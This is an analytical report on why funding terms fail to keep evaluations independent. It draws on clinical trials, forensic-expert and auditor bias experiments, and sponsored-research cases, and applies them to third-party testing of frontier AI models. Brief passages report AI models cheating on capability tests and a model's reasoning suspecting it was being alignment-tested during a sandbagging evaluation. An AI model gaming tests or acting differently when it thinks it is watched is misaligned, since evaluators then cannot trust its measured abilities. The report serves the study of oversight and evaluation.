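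The calculation assumes that the mislabelled trials are like other trials with company involvement. If companies mostly conceal their role when the results are unusually flattering, the gap could disappear or reverse. But mislabelling doesn't make a null result evidence for the clause, because the observed gap would also be small if company involvement made no difference.

The smaller, observed gap is the relevant one for a reader deciding whether to trust a published no-role statement, since she can't tell which statements are wrong either. Someone deciding whether to write a clause into a contract and enforce it should care about the true gap, which better records could help researchers estimate. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* says protocols should state any authority that sponsors and funders have over a trial's design, conduct, analysis and reporting. Researchers could sort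 trials by that authority instead of by what the papers disclose.

### JAMA's independent statisticians

JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association, came closer to testing an enforced rule. From July 2005, it required academic statisticians to independently analyse the data from every company-sponsored trial it published, whether or not the company would have volunteered for this. Companies could still take part in their trials, but they could no longer rely on their own analysis alone.

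Wager, Mhaskar and colleagues (2010), in *JAMA Published Fewer Industry-Funded Studies*, counted randomised trials in the three years before and after the rule began. They compared JAMA with the New England Journal of Medicine and The Lancet, which had no such rule. They counted a trial as a company trial even if a company supplied only drugs or equipment.

| Journal | Company trials before | Company trials after | Share of all randomised trials |
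|---|---|---|---|
| JAMA | 107 | 63 | 60% before, 47% after |
| New England Journal of Medicine | 155 | 196 | 60% before, 71% after |
| The Lancet | 106 | 129 | 53% before, 61% after |

The number of JAMA trials with only non-commercial funding barely changed, from 69 to 67, so the rule is a plausible reason for the fall in company-funded trials. Wager and colleagues think companies most likely sent their trials to other journals, but they couldn't tell whether JAMA had received fewer company trials or rejected more of them. The rule doesn't explain as well why jointly funded trials fell from 23 to 5 while trials that companies funded alone fell only from 49 to 39, since academics generally analyse jointly funded trials anyway.

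They did not measure whether the published trials became more reliable. If companies took their most doubtful analyses to other journals, JAMA's readers benefited, but medicine as a whole may have gained almost nothing.

JAMA dropped the rule in June 2013. No other major journal had adopted it, according to American Medical News (2013), and JAMA's editor, Howard Bauchner, cited improvements in reporting standards. He also wrote that the additional analyses had generally not changed the results meaningfully over the previous two years. This is the closest thing to evidence that the rule had no benefit, but it covers only trials that companies still submitted knowing that an outsider would check the numbers. Reanalyzing the same data also can't correct a weak comparison treatment or reveal an unpublished trial.

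Drug companies that disliked JAMA's rule still needed another prestigious journal to publish their trials, but an AI developer can reject an evaluator's terms and rely on internal tests unless a law or code requires an outside evaluation.

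## How can funding bias a result when nobody interferes?

A developer's money can bias an evaluation in four ways that a non-interference clause does not prevent. The developer can pick an evaluator who is likely to be lenient, or set a question and terms of access that make a danger hard to find. The evaluator may soften a report in the hope of getting more work, or drift towards the developer's view without noticing. Experiments with forensic experts and auditors are fairly good evidence of this drift. For dangerous-capability evaluations, though, restricted access is probably the bigger problem, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe even if everyone reports the results honestly.

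### Choosing a lenient evaluator

Prosecutors and defence lawyers in the United States look for expert witnesses who are likely to support their side, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*. An expert chosen this way can be completely honest, because the lawyer only needs to know how the expert usually sees such cases.

An invented example shows how much the choice of evaluator can matter. Suppose a perfect evaluation would give a model a risk score of 50, and the developer treats any score below 45 as safe enough for release. Five honest evaluators are available, but some are consistently stricter than others. One might count a dangerous task that the model almost finished as a warning sign, while another counts only complete successes. Their scores differ from the perfect score by an average of zero, with a standard deviation of 10 points.

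An evaluator picked at random has a 31 percent chance of reporting a reassuring score, meaning one below 45. If the developer can foresee the five evaluators' leanings and picks the most lenient, it fails to get a reassuring score only when all five would report 45 or more. The probability of that is 0.69⁵, or about 16 percent. The developer therefore gets a reassuring score about 84 percent of the time, although the model is the same and nobody has altered anything.

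The calculation assumes that the leanings are normally distributed, independent of each other and the same from one model to the next. It also assumes that nothing else affects the score and that the developer predicts the leanings perfectly. With only two evaluators to choose from, the figure falls to 52 percent. With five evaluators and a correlation of only 0.5 between the developer's guesses and the true leanings, it is a little over half, still well above 31 percent.

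A developer that cannot predict which evaluator will score lowest could also reach 84 percent by hiring all five and publishing only the lowest score. A clause that protects publication should prevent this, but it would not stop a developer from hiring only the evaluator it expects to be most lenient.

Developers can also select among models instead of evaluators. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, before it released Llama 4. Testing that many variants makes a flattering score more likely, even if the leaderboard treats each one fairly.

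Nobody seems to have measured AI evaluators' leanings, so the 10 points are a guess. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators use different threat models, scoring rules and procedures, and often don't spell out what counts as a pass. A developer that has read a few of the evaluators' earlier reports could probably guess which of them would be strict. The paper recommends standard terms of engagement to prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors.

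Evaluators also choose whom they work for, and their views can affect that choice. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about whose requests they would accept in death penalty cases. Eighteen would work for the defence but not the prosecution, none would do the reverse, 140 would work for either side or the court, and 42 would refuse all such work. On a scale of support for the death penalty from 1 to 9, the 18 averaged 2.0 and the 140 averaged 3.3. Researchers who distrust AI developers may similarly refuse to sign the developers' confidentiality agreements, which would leave a group of evaluators more sympathetic to developers.

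### Setting the question

Clinical researchers have described how a funder can shape research without pressing anyone for a particular result. Østengaard, Lundh and colleagues interviewed 20 researchers for *Influence and management of conflicts of interest in randomised clinical trials* (2020). Half had worked on about 38 trials or more, and eight had been involved in trials that they believed someone had tried to influence because of a conflict of interest. Some examples were crude, such as a company that blocked access to the data after its drug turned out to be harmful.

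One researcher said in an interview that companies want a certain answer, but "I have never felt pressured into getting that answer". The researcher described a subtler influence. The team ran only trials that might answer the companies' questions, and companies would pay for many further analyses if a trial succeeded and none if it failed.

Another interviewee's best examples of managing conflicts of interest were trials in which the company took no part in the design, analysis or reporting but still approved the general research questions. An AI developer could likewise give an evaluator complete freedom to study whether a model helps with biological weapons, even if the more worrying question is whether it can break into computer networks.

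Interviews like these can't show how common the problem is, and only 20 of the 52 researchers approached agreed to take part. Some interviewees thought governments' conflicts of interest were at least as serious as companies'. One had negotiated with health departments that wanted to be able to veto papers if they disliked the results. Public funding therefore wouldn't guarantee an evaluator's independence, especially if the government had a political stake in the answer.

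### How a weak test can make a model look safe

Unlike a drug trial, which receives the whole drug, an AI evaluator can receive the right model and still see only part of what it can do. If elicitation is weak, the model may fail a task only because it ran out of computing budget or lacked a tool that a real attacker would have.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at UK AISI, 2026) measures how much the computing budget affects results. The researchers gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far more tokens than usual on five sets of problems, and let them submit repeated answers. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget beyond the top of its usual range.

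| Problems | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (software) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

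A larger budget doesn't help everywhere. The usual budgets for the software problems were already large. The gains on the first two sets also varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath set contained only 12 problems.

Cyberattacks are more worrying. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures cyber tasks by how long they would take a skilled human. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated length of task that the best models could complete 80 percent of the time from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. On a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens.

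Suppose a developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards once a model can reliably do eight hours of expert cyberattack work. An evaluator with the smaller budget would report two hours, and the developer could release the model with its existing safeguards. An evaluator with the larger budget would report 14 hours. Both reports would describe their tests accurately, and the developer would not have interfered with either.

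Newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones do, so a budget that was adequate for last year's model may be too small to reveal much of what this year's can do. A developer that reuses its old contract terms could therefore make its evaluations less informative.

Evaluators can be as short of time as they are of tokens. Brundage and colleagues write that evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks and often get only days, with a fraction of the developer's computing power. Several of these researchers work for evaluators, which would benefit from better access, but specific cases support their account. For example, Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

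This kind of error is harder to average away than an evaluator's leanings. Combining scores helps when one evaluator is too strict and another too lenient, but if the developer gives both of them five days and a small budget, both will probably underestimate the model. Evaluators can also overestimate a model, because models sometimes cheat on tests. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle software tasks of about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after people reviewed the results and excluded successes that came from cheating. An evaluator with too little time might miss the cheating.

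Alignment evaluations also depend on access to a model's written reasoning. When Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform to avoid restrictions, the model answered correctly. But in 52 percent of the samples, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested.

Both of these cases come from OpenAI's guidance, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which calls avoidable weak elicitation "a measurement failure". OpenAI says it now gives evaluators specific advice on drawing out its models' full ability. This is a good sign, since a developer that wanted only reassuring results would have little reason to offer such advice. UK AISI's results also contain no evidence that developers restrict budgets to look safe. They may have a release date to meet or too few chips to spare, but the restriction hides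 the same abilities whatever the reason.

### Taking the client's side without meaning to

Professionals are often unaware of how much a conflict of interest has compromised them, according to *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006). This is hard to test in real court cases because lawyers choose their experts.

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, got around this by deceiving 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. They trained the experts for two days in scoring sex offenders' risk of reoffending. Weeks later, the experts returned for what they thought was paid consulting. Some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence, but all scored the same four offenders.

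Each expert first met a supposed lawyer for their side, who made the mildly slanted remarks that real lawyers make. A defence lawyer, for example, might say that not every sex offender is likely to reoffend. The experts received $400 and heard hints of more paid work, but nobody told them what to conclude.

Experts who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they worked for the defence. The gap was as large as 0.85 standard deviations, which would put the average prosecution expert's score above those of about 80 percent of the defence experts. The effect was larger on the more subjective of the two scoring tools, and not every expert showed it. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the experts didn't recognise the bias in themselves even after the researchers sent them their scores for comparison.

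This is strong evidence that an honest expert's judgement can favour the client. A non-interference clause would have made no difference, since the supposed lawyers never interfered with the scoring. But the experiment only compared the two opposing sides with each other, so it does not show how far either group was from a neutral expert. An AI evaluator also has no opposing side to compare itself with, and usually hears only the developer's account of how the model works.

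Later experiments have had mixed results. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave 159 psychologists and psychology students a summary of a child abuse case and told them which side had hired them. The side did not significantly affect how credible they found the child's statement, but it did affect which evidence they emphasised, and a structured method for weighing competing explanations did not fix this. The participants were playing a role for a voucher worth a few euros, so this was a weaker test than the experiment with 108 practising experts.

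Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found a smaller effect among accountants. They gave 139 auditors from the largest US firms five difficult cases that the accounting rules did not clearly settle. Half read that the company under review had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those working for the investor. The auditors' own estimates of the right figures differed in the same direction, but that difference was not statistically significant.

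The imaginary client's effect is a little surprising, since no real fee was involved and the consent form's title mentioned "Auditor independence and bias". The unclear rules probably contributed, because an auditor could favour the client without contradicting any of them. AI evaluators face similar choices when they decide whether a model's half-finished attack counts as a success.

### Is it the money, or the hope of more?

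The forensic experiment combined a fee, a friendly briefing and the prospect of more work, so nobody can tell which mattered most. Moore and colleagues tried to separate the effects of different kinds of payment in a second experiment, with 112 people recruited through newspaper advertisements and on two campuses. In each group of four, a buyer and a seller negotiated the price of a company, each advised by an agent. Some agents received a fixed fee, some a commission, and others depended on their client to reward them afterwards with "future business".

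The agents then estimated the company's value, and only the researchers saw their estimates. A panel of professors had valued the company at $14 million, and agents earned a bonus if they came within $3 million of that. On average, the sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million and the buyers' agents $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.13 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the professors' valuation.

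The type of payment made no significant difference to these private estimates. Even agents on a fixed fee, who had nothing to gain from favouring their client, were biased. OpenAI's rule that payment never depends on results may therefore leave much of this bias in place. However, the agents had first acted as advocates, which AI evaluators are not supposed to do. Each combination of role and payment also had only about nine agents, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of payment.

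The hope of future business changed what agents told their clients. Only 17 percent of agents with that hope simply endorsed the client's valuation, compared with about half of the others. But two thirds of the changes they suggested were towards a more extreme valuation in the client's favour, so their more frequent suggestions were not a sign of independence. An evaluator who wants to be invited back may similarly work harder and raise more points without being more critical.

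AI evaluators also hope for access to the developer's next model, but nobody seems to have measured how much this affects their findings. There is too little laboratory evidence on how the prospect of future business affects judgment to settle the question. Field experiments that changed who pays inspectors offer a better test.

### Does reputation keep evaluators honest?

Evaluators have a strong reason to be accurate, because their work is worth little if nobody believes it. If an evaluator found no serious cyber risk in a model that criminals then used to shut down a hospital, the evaluator's reputation would suffer and developers would gain less from hiring it. Some economists have made a similar argument about auditors, who can also be sued. The argument may be stronger for AI, because other researchers can test a model within days of its release and expose a serious mistake.

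Moore and colleagues doubt that these incentives balance. They argue that the client's wishes are immediate and obvious, while punishment for a mistake is distant and uncertain. The auditors in their first experiment should have been unusually aware of the danger, because they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that collapsed after being convicted of obstructing justice (the Supreme Court later overturned the conviction). Several worried that their old employer's fate would reflect badly on them, but the auditors still approved more of the accounting when they were working for the company.

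Reputation also works only if people can trace a mistake to the evaluator. An evaluator that missed a danger could often truthfully reply that it had tested an earlier version for five days on a small budget. If the developer uses the model only internally, outsiders can't repeat the test. An evaluator that fears for its reputation also can't correct a bias it doesn't know it has. The agents in the second experiment were badly wrong despite a $3 bonus for accuracy, though that is a much smaller incentive than protecting a career.

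Selection is even harder to address through reputation. All five evaluators in the example are honest, and each could defend its scoring method. If the developer hires only the most lenient one, readers never learn what the other four would have reported, so they can't tell whether a good score reflects a safe model or a lenient evaluator. They could start to tell if several evaluators regularly tested the same models under the same conditions and published their scores.

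## What happened when independence terms were tested in sponsored academic research?

In the five cases below, no sponsor clearly broke its contract with the researchers, but the terms protected the research less than they seemed to. One contract let the sponsor block publication, and others let the sponsor end a study early. In two cases, the sponsor or its allies settled the important questions before there was a contract. In the last case, the sponsor controlled the data and could change what was being studied. These cases show how independence terms fail in more detail than surveys of hundreds of trials can, though they can't show how often that happens.

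### The sponsor's consent

In the late 1980s, Betty Dong and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, compared four versions of levothyroxine, a drug for people whose thyroid glands produce too little hormone. One was Synthroid, the dominant brand, whose maker sponsored the study. The sponsor had approved the study's design by February 1988, according to a chronology by the law firm Alexander Law Group.

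Dong signed a contract with the sponsor's predecessor in 1987 that barred her from making her results public without the company's permission (Daily Bruin, 1997). Her study found that the cheaper versions worked just as well. When it ended in 1990, the sponsor, by then called Boots Pharmaceuticals, objected, and it eventually invoked a clause in the contract (Los Angeles Times, 1997).

The clause restricted only publication. Dong could run the study properly and reach a conclusion the sponsor disliked, so a non-interference clause limited to methods and analysis would not have helped her. University policy should have helped, since the contracts manual called freedom to publish "fundamental to the university", but the university's lawyers advised Dong that publishing without permission could put her in breach of contract.

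The Wall Street Journal and the San Francisco Chronicle made the dispute public. The US Food and Drug Administration then intervened, and the company, by then merged into Knoll Pharmaceutical, agreed with the university to let Dong submit the paper. It appeared in April 1997, about seven years after the study ended. Dong's team estimated that patients would save $356 million a year if generics made up half of all levothyroxine prescriptions. At that rate, seven years of delay would have cost patients about $2.5 billion, although many doctors might have kept prescribing Synthroid anyway.

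Pharmacies sold these drugs throughout the dispute, so another funder could have paid someone to repeat the study. But if a developer blocked a report on an unreleased model, nobody else could test the model without the developer's permission.

### The right to end a study

A sponsor that cannot veto publication may still be able to stop the work before there is anything to publish. Coca-Cola states on its website that the researchers it funds have full control of their studies and that it has no right to prevent publication. *Always read the small print* (Steele, Ruskin and colleagues, 2019) compared these claims with five of the company's agreements with four North American universities. Ruskin co-directs U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group that investigates the food industry. The group found the five agreements among 87,013 pages it obtained through 129 records requests to public bodies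 in five countries.

The agreements generally gave Coca-Cola the right to read and comment on papers, and the researchers could reject its comments. At the University of South Carolina, the company could also redact its confidential information and delay publication by up to 120 days to seek a patent or protect its proprietary interests. Such terms are common in industry contracts and look tolerable on their own.

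The termination clauses gave the company more power. In South Carolina, Coca-Cola could end the agreement on 15 days' written notice without giving a reason. A 2012 agreement with the Pennington Biomedical Research Center, part of Louisiana State University, covered a study of what people drink while exercising in the heat and set stricter terms for what followed termination. If Coca-Cola ended the study early, the centre had to stop at once, return the company's data and deliver "all work in progress, including incomplete work". The centre also needed Coca-Cola's written approval to publish anything before its final report, although the same clause stated that the company would not be approving the content.

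Together, these terms could let Coca-Cola stop an unwelcome paper without formally vetoing it or asking anyone to change a finding. Suppose the centre's regular reports show that a sports drink does no better than water. The researchers want to publish early, but Coca-Cola withholds its approval, which the muddled wording arguably allows, and then terminates the study. The researchers hand over their unfinished work and never write the final report, so they never reach the point where they could publish freely.

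Steele and colleagues found no evidence that Coca-Cola had ever done this. They found that it had apparently dropped a programme in South Carolina without explaining why, but nothing connected that decision to the results. Coca-Cola's spokeswoman emphasised the lack of evidence in response to the study, according to Times Higher Education's *Academics 'should upload research contracts alongside papers'*.

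This is somewhat reassuring, but a right to terminate can put pressure on researchers even if the sponsor never uses it. A professor who pays three junior colleagues from a grant knows that they could lose their income in 15 days. If she softens a conclusion to be safe, the sponsor has no reason to terminate and her emails will contain no threat, so the records would look much the same as if the sponsor had never given her cause to worry.

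Sponsors need some way to end a research agreement, because a research team may fail to deliver the work or its leader may bully people. Steele and colleagues accept such reasons but argue that they don't justify a right to terminate without giving a reason.

An AI developer could stop an evaluation faster than Coca-Cola could stop a study, because it can cut off access to a model in minutes. The evaluator might keep the results it had collected, but it couldn't finish the test or check a surprising finding. The contract excerpts OpenAI published in 2025 don't cover termination, so outsiders can't tell when OpenAI may end an evaluation or what the evaluator must then return.

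### What "unrestricted" meant

The Coca-Cola documents also show a researcher negotiating a less restrictive agreement. A draft agreement with the University of Toronto would have let the company "approve (or reject)" any communication about the grant. The researcher, John Sievenpiper, objected that this was "very restrictive for being an 'unrestricted grant'". After a long exchange of emails, Coca-Cola agreed to require only that the two sides consult each other in good faith. Steele and colleagues note that his ongoing relationship with the company may have helped. Still, the exchange suggests that some restrictive terms remain in contracts because nobody asks the sponsor to remove them.

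The published papers revealed little about these terms. One paper from South Carolina described its support as an "unrestricted research grant from The Coca-Cola Company". But Tommy Coggins, who managed sponsored awards at the university, wrote in an email that the studies ran under a research agreement and were not unrestricted. He also wrote that several of the university's agreements gave Coca-Cola "a substantial say" in how researchers conducted the work, though he considered this typical of industry contracts and saw nothing wrong with it.

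Nutrition Insight's *Suppressing science?* reported Coca-Cola's reply that the agreements concerned research from before 2016, when it formally brought its principles together. That only partly answers the criticism, because the company said on its website that the principles applied to research it had funded since 2010. Coca-Cola repeated in its reply to the BMJ (2019) that it had no right to prevent publication of that research. This is probably true on a narrow reading, since ending a study early isn't quite the same as blocking a paper.

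Five agreements are a small sample, and the universities may have withheld others. Steele and colleagues think any missing contracts would probably be worse than the ones they obtained, but that is a guess.

### Who can rewrite the terms

Independence terms can also fail when the people they bind are free to waive or change them. The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World began in 2017 with a promise of about $1 billion over 12 years from the tobacco company Philip Morris International. Its president, Derek Yach, who had worked for the World Health Organization, claimed that the foundation's legal documents fully insulated it from the industry and that "no Board member can have ties to tobacco companies".

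The foundation put those documents on its website, which let critics check the claims. In *Philip Morris International-funded 'Foundation for a Smoke-Free World'*, van der Eijk, Bero and Malone read its certificate of incorporation, bylaws and pledge agreement with PMI. They found no rule barring board members from having ties to the industry. The bylaws required people to disclose financial interests in tobacco companies, but the board could then waive the conflict by a majority vote. The policy did not cover friendships or scientific collaborations. A committee was to oversee the science, but the board appointed its members and could remove them at any time without a reason.

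According to Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*, the pledge agreement required PMI to keep paying only if the foundation had not "rescinded, amended or modified" its purpose and worked exclusively towards it. That purpose centred on alternatives to cigarettes, and PMI already sold such products. The McCabe Centre, a legal research group, calculated that departing from that purpose could cost the foundation up to $960 million, or 12 years of payments at $80 million a year.

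So a scientist with a grant from the foundation might have complete freedom to study whether smokers who switch to another nicotine product live longer. But the foundation could not decide that its money would do more good helping people give up nicotine altogether without risking its income. PMI did not need to interfere with any single study, because Yach had privately negotiated the foundation's purpose with the company before the foundation existed.

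In September 2020, the foundation and PMI weakened the main independence term in their agreement. The original had promised freedom from PMI's "influence, whether direct or indirect". BMJ's *The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World* (2021) reports that the new version promised freedom only from "improper influence" and added that the foundation could exchange information with PMI. One innocent explanation is that a ban on all influence could make even an ordinary conversation a breach. But the agreement left the foundation and PMI to decide what was improper, and grant recipients and readers had no say in the change.

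Philip Morris's Thai subsidiary once defended the arrangement by saying that the company could not have "any influence" over the foundation's spending or activities, according to The Nation's *Philip Morris Thailand denies involvement*. That claim fits the original wording much better than the amended wording. An AI evaluator could be in a similar position if it quoted its first contract with a developer in a report written under its third.

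Most of this evidence comes from committed opponents of the tobacco industry, and it shows what PMI could do more clearly than what it did. The loopholes are not in doubt, since anyone could read them, but none of these critics identified a particular study whose results PMI had changed. A former employee alleged in a lawsuit that the foundation was coordinating with the industry, but the parties settled in June 2021, so no court ruled on the allegation.

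PMI ended the pledge in 2023 with a last payment of $122.5 million, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Philip Morris International ends funding commitment*. The foundation's new chief executive announced that any scepticism about its independence could now "be laid to rest". Corporate Accountability rejected that claim in *Once a front group, always a front group* (2023). He had a point about the future, because PMI could no longer threaten to withhold payments. But the company had already helped choose the foundation's purpose and first president.

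### Contact before the separation

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, thought it could use companies' money without their influence. It planned a trial to find out whether moderate drinking protects the heart, randomly assigning 7,800 people either to abstain or to have one drink a day. The trial would cost around $100 million. The National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism, part of the NIH, would contribute $20 million, and five alcohol companies, including Heineken and Diageo, would contribute $67.7 million, according to MDLinx's *NIH withdrawal from controversial trial leaves the question*.

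The companies would give the money to a non-profit foundation linked to the NIH, and the agency would choose the research team in an open competition. NIH staff were not supposed to solicit the gifts. On paper, this is a stronger safeguard than a non-interference clause, because it puts two organisations between the sponsor and the researcher.

But the contact had begun in 2013, years before the separation took effect. An NIH working group found frequent emails among the institute's senior staff, selected scientists and industry representatives. These emails came before the foundation was involved and before the NIH invited applications, according to MDedge's report on the findings. The scientists included Kenneth Mukamal, who later led the trial. The working group concluded that the early contact had "effectively steered funding" to him, according to Medical Brief.

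According to CMAJ's *$100m alcohol study is cancelled amid pro-industry "bias"*, the officials had also told executives that the industry-funded trial could provide the evidence needed for alcohol "to be recommended as part of a healthy diet". The working group concluded that the interactions appeared to have deliberately slanted the trial's premise towards finding a benefit.

The working group considered the trial too small and too short, and its main combined outcome left out heart failure. The trial therefore "could show benefits while missing harms", according to the group's report, as quoted by Healio (2018). Drinking can cause cancers that take decades to appear, so a short trial might detect an early benefit to the heart but miss some of the most serious harm.

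The companies may never have asked for any of this. Scientists who need $67.7 million from brewers and distillers can work out for themselves which trial those companies would like to fund. If the trial had finished, the published paper might truthfully have included a statement that the companies had no role in the design. Influence before a contract is hard for a clause to prevent because the researchers have already adapted the proposal to the funder's interests by the time the clause takes effect.

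The New York Times exposed the contacts in March 2018, about a month after enrolment began, and the NIH opened its own investigation. Outsourcing-Pharma's *NIH halts trial funding following 'significant process irregularities'* (2018) reported that some of the institute's staff had hidden key facts from colleagues and from the foundation. The foundation therefore lacked information it needed to keep the two sides apart. The trial had enrolled just 105 people when the NIH suspended it in May (DAIC, 2018), and the agency ended it in June.

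Mukamal's hospital defended him as an experienced researcher who had led dozens of important studies. The trial never produced a result, so nobody can know whether its findings would have been misleading. The NIH stopped it partly because people would have had little reason to believe whatever it found. George Koob, the institute's director, called the trial "irrevocably damaged", according to MPR News' *NIH cancels study of possible alcohol effects* (2018). By then the project had spent $11.8 million of the companies' money and $4 million of the government's.

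AI evaluators also talk to developers before they sign anything. Some of this is unavoidable, because an evaluator can't plan a test without knowing roughly what access it will have. But the two sides may also decide in those talks which risks the evaluator will examine, and a later statement that the developer had no role wouldn't have to mention the talks.

### Independence by permission

Meta's studies of the 2020 US election had much better terms than the other four cases. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics to study how the two platforms affected politics, and they planned 17 papers. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company. The academics controlled how the studies were designed, interpreted and framed, and hired their own public relations team.

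The project also had an official observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He watched more than 500 hours of meetings, held 41 interviews with members of the Meta and academic teams, and could read emails, drafts and the project's governing documents. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Wagner said he considered the studies rigorous and trustworthy but did not think the project should be a model for others, because the academics had "independence by permission from Meta". He went further in his published commentary, writing that independence by permission "is not independent at all" (Times Higher Education, *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?*).

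The academics needed Meta's permission most for access, and Meta could refuse their requests on privacy or legal grounds. It let them test changes such as switching users to a feed in reverse chronological order. They could therefore measure the effect of turning off parts of Facebook, but they could not test whether new features of their own might reduce polarisation, because Meta did not let them create any.

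Because the academics refused Meta's money, they depended more on its staff. Outside researchers often become temporary employees of a social media company so that they can use its raw data. These academics declined, so they could check the code and watch Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen, but they never had the raw data on their own computers. AI evaluators may face the same trade-off between financial independence and access if a developer gives the best access only to people it employs or pays.

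Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information. In one incident that fits this description, the academics on a paper asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta would not provide it. After the journal had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the academics could have used network data. When one of them objected that Meta had refused, the researcher explained that the company had other kinds of network data, which another team on the project was using. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta's staff had held back or misunderstood the request. A term that gives an evaluator whatever it asks for has the same weakness, because the evaluator can only ask for what it knows exists.

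Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers recommended first finishing the experiments they expected to show the smallest effects. The academics agreed, and there were good practical reasons to do so, since these experiments were the easiest to analyse and the most likely to get into a leading journal. But the first four papers led to a series of headlines suggesting that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation. Only six papers had appeared by December 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*.

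The academics' control over their papers did not extend to what Meta told the public about them. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, presented the results as further evidence that the company's platforms alone do not cause harmful polarisation. Wagner thought some of Clegg's claims went beyond the papers, and the journal Science objected too. Meta had wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers came out, but held back when the academics protested.

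### A product that changed during the test

A more serious problem surfaced a year later. One of the first papers, by Andrew Guess and colleagues, compared Facebook's usual algorithmic feed with a chronological feed from September 24 to December 23, 2020. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9 percent lower in the algorithmic feed, so a reader could easily conclude that Facebook's algorithm protects people from misinformation.

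But Meta had changed the algorithm during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that around the election the company made 63 emergency changes to the news feed to limit false claims of voter fraud, and that Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 percent after election day.

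The possible effect can be estimated roughly. Of the experiment's 91 days, 51 came after election day. Suppose that the emergency changes caused the whole 24 percent fall, that they did not affect the chronological feed, and that people used Facebook at a steady rate. Without the changes, the algorithmic feed would then have contained about 32 percent less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 40.9 percent less. If the changes had been in place for the whole experiment, the estimate without them would still be about 22 percent less. On these assumptions, the usual algorithm did better than the chronological feed, but by a smaller margin than the paper suggested.

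This is only an illustration, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues also acknowledge that other factors varied, including the amount of election misinformation. If misinformation surged after the election, the changes may have had a larger effect than 24 percent.

Guess and colleagues had written that the results might have differed under another ranking system. This caveat is a fair defence of the experiment, since both groups used Facebook over the same three months and the comparison was accurate for that period. It is a weaker defence of any general conclusion about Facebook's algorithm, because it didn't mention that the system had changed during the experiment.

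There is no evidence that Meta made the changes to improve the study's results, and it had an obvious and respectable reason to make them during a disputed election. But Bagchi and colleagues note that a company that knows it is being studied could adjust its product to look better. Although the academics had registered their own plans in advance, no rule required Meta to register such changes. AI developers can also change a model, its instructions or its safety filters during an evaluation, and an evaluator that can reach the model only through the developer's servers may not notice.

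The critics also relied on Meta for data, although they stated that the company had no involvement in their work and did not review it. Meta had not updated the dataset since 2022, so nobody could use it to repeat their check on a more recent election.

### Where the terms failed

The table sorts the five cases by the points at which a funder can affect a study. It groups early termination with renewal because both depend on whether the funder is willing to continue.

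| Point of influence | What happened |
|---|---|
| Choice of researchers | Early contact steered the drinking trial to one scientist; PMI negotiated with Yach before he became the foundation's president |
| Question | PMI tied its money to alternatives to cigarettes; Meta ruled out experiments with new features |
| Design | Officials and scientists discussed the drinking trial with the industry before the separation began |
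| Access | Meta held the raw data and changed the product during the study |
| Analysis and wording | Coca-Cola could comment on papers, but no case produced proof that a sponsor had altered a result |
| Publication | Dong's sponsor held back her results for years |
| Termination and renewal | Coca-Cola could end studies without a reason; PMI could stop paying if the foundation changed its purpose |

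A typical non-interference clause protects analysis and wording most strongly, and these caused the least visible trouble. Such clauses may work, or most academics may refuse to change a result anyway. Interference may also be harder to spot here, because a softened sentence leaves less evidence than a blocked paper or a cancelled trial. We can't tell from the five cases which explanation is right, but they suggest that an evaluator who negotiates hard over a report's wording and accepts the developer's standard terms on everything else is probably focusing on the wrong part of the contract.

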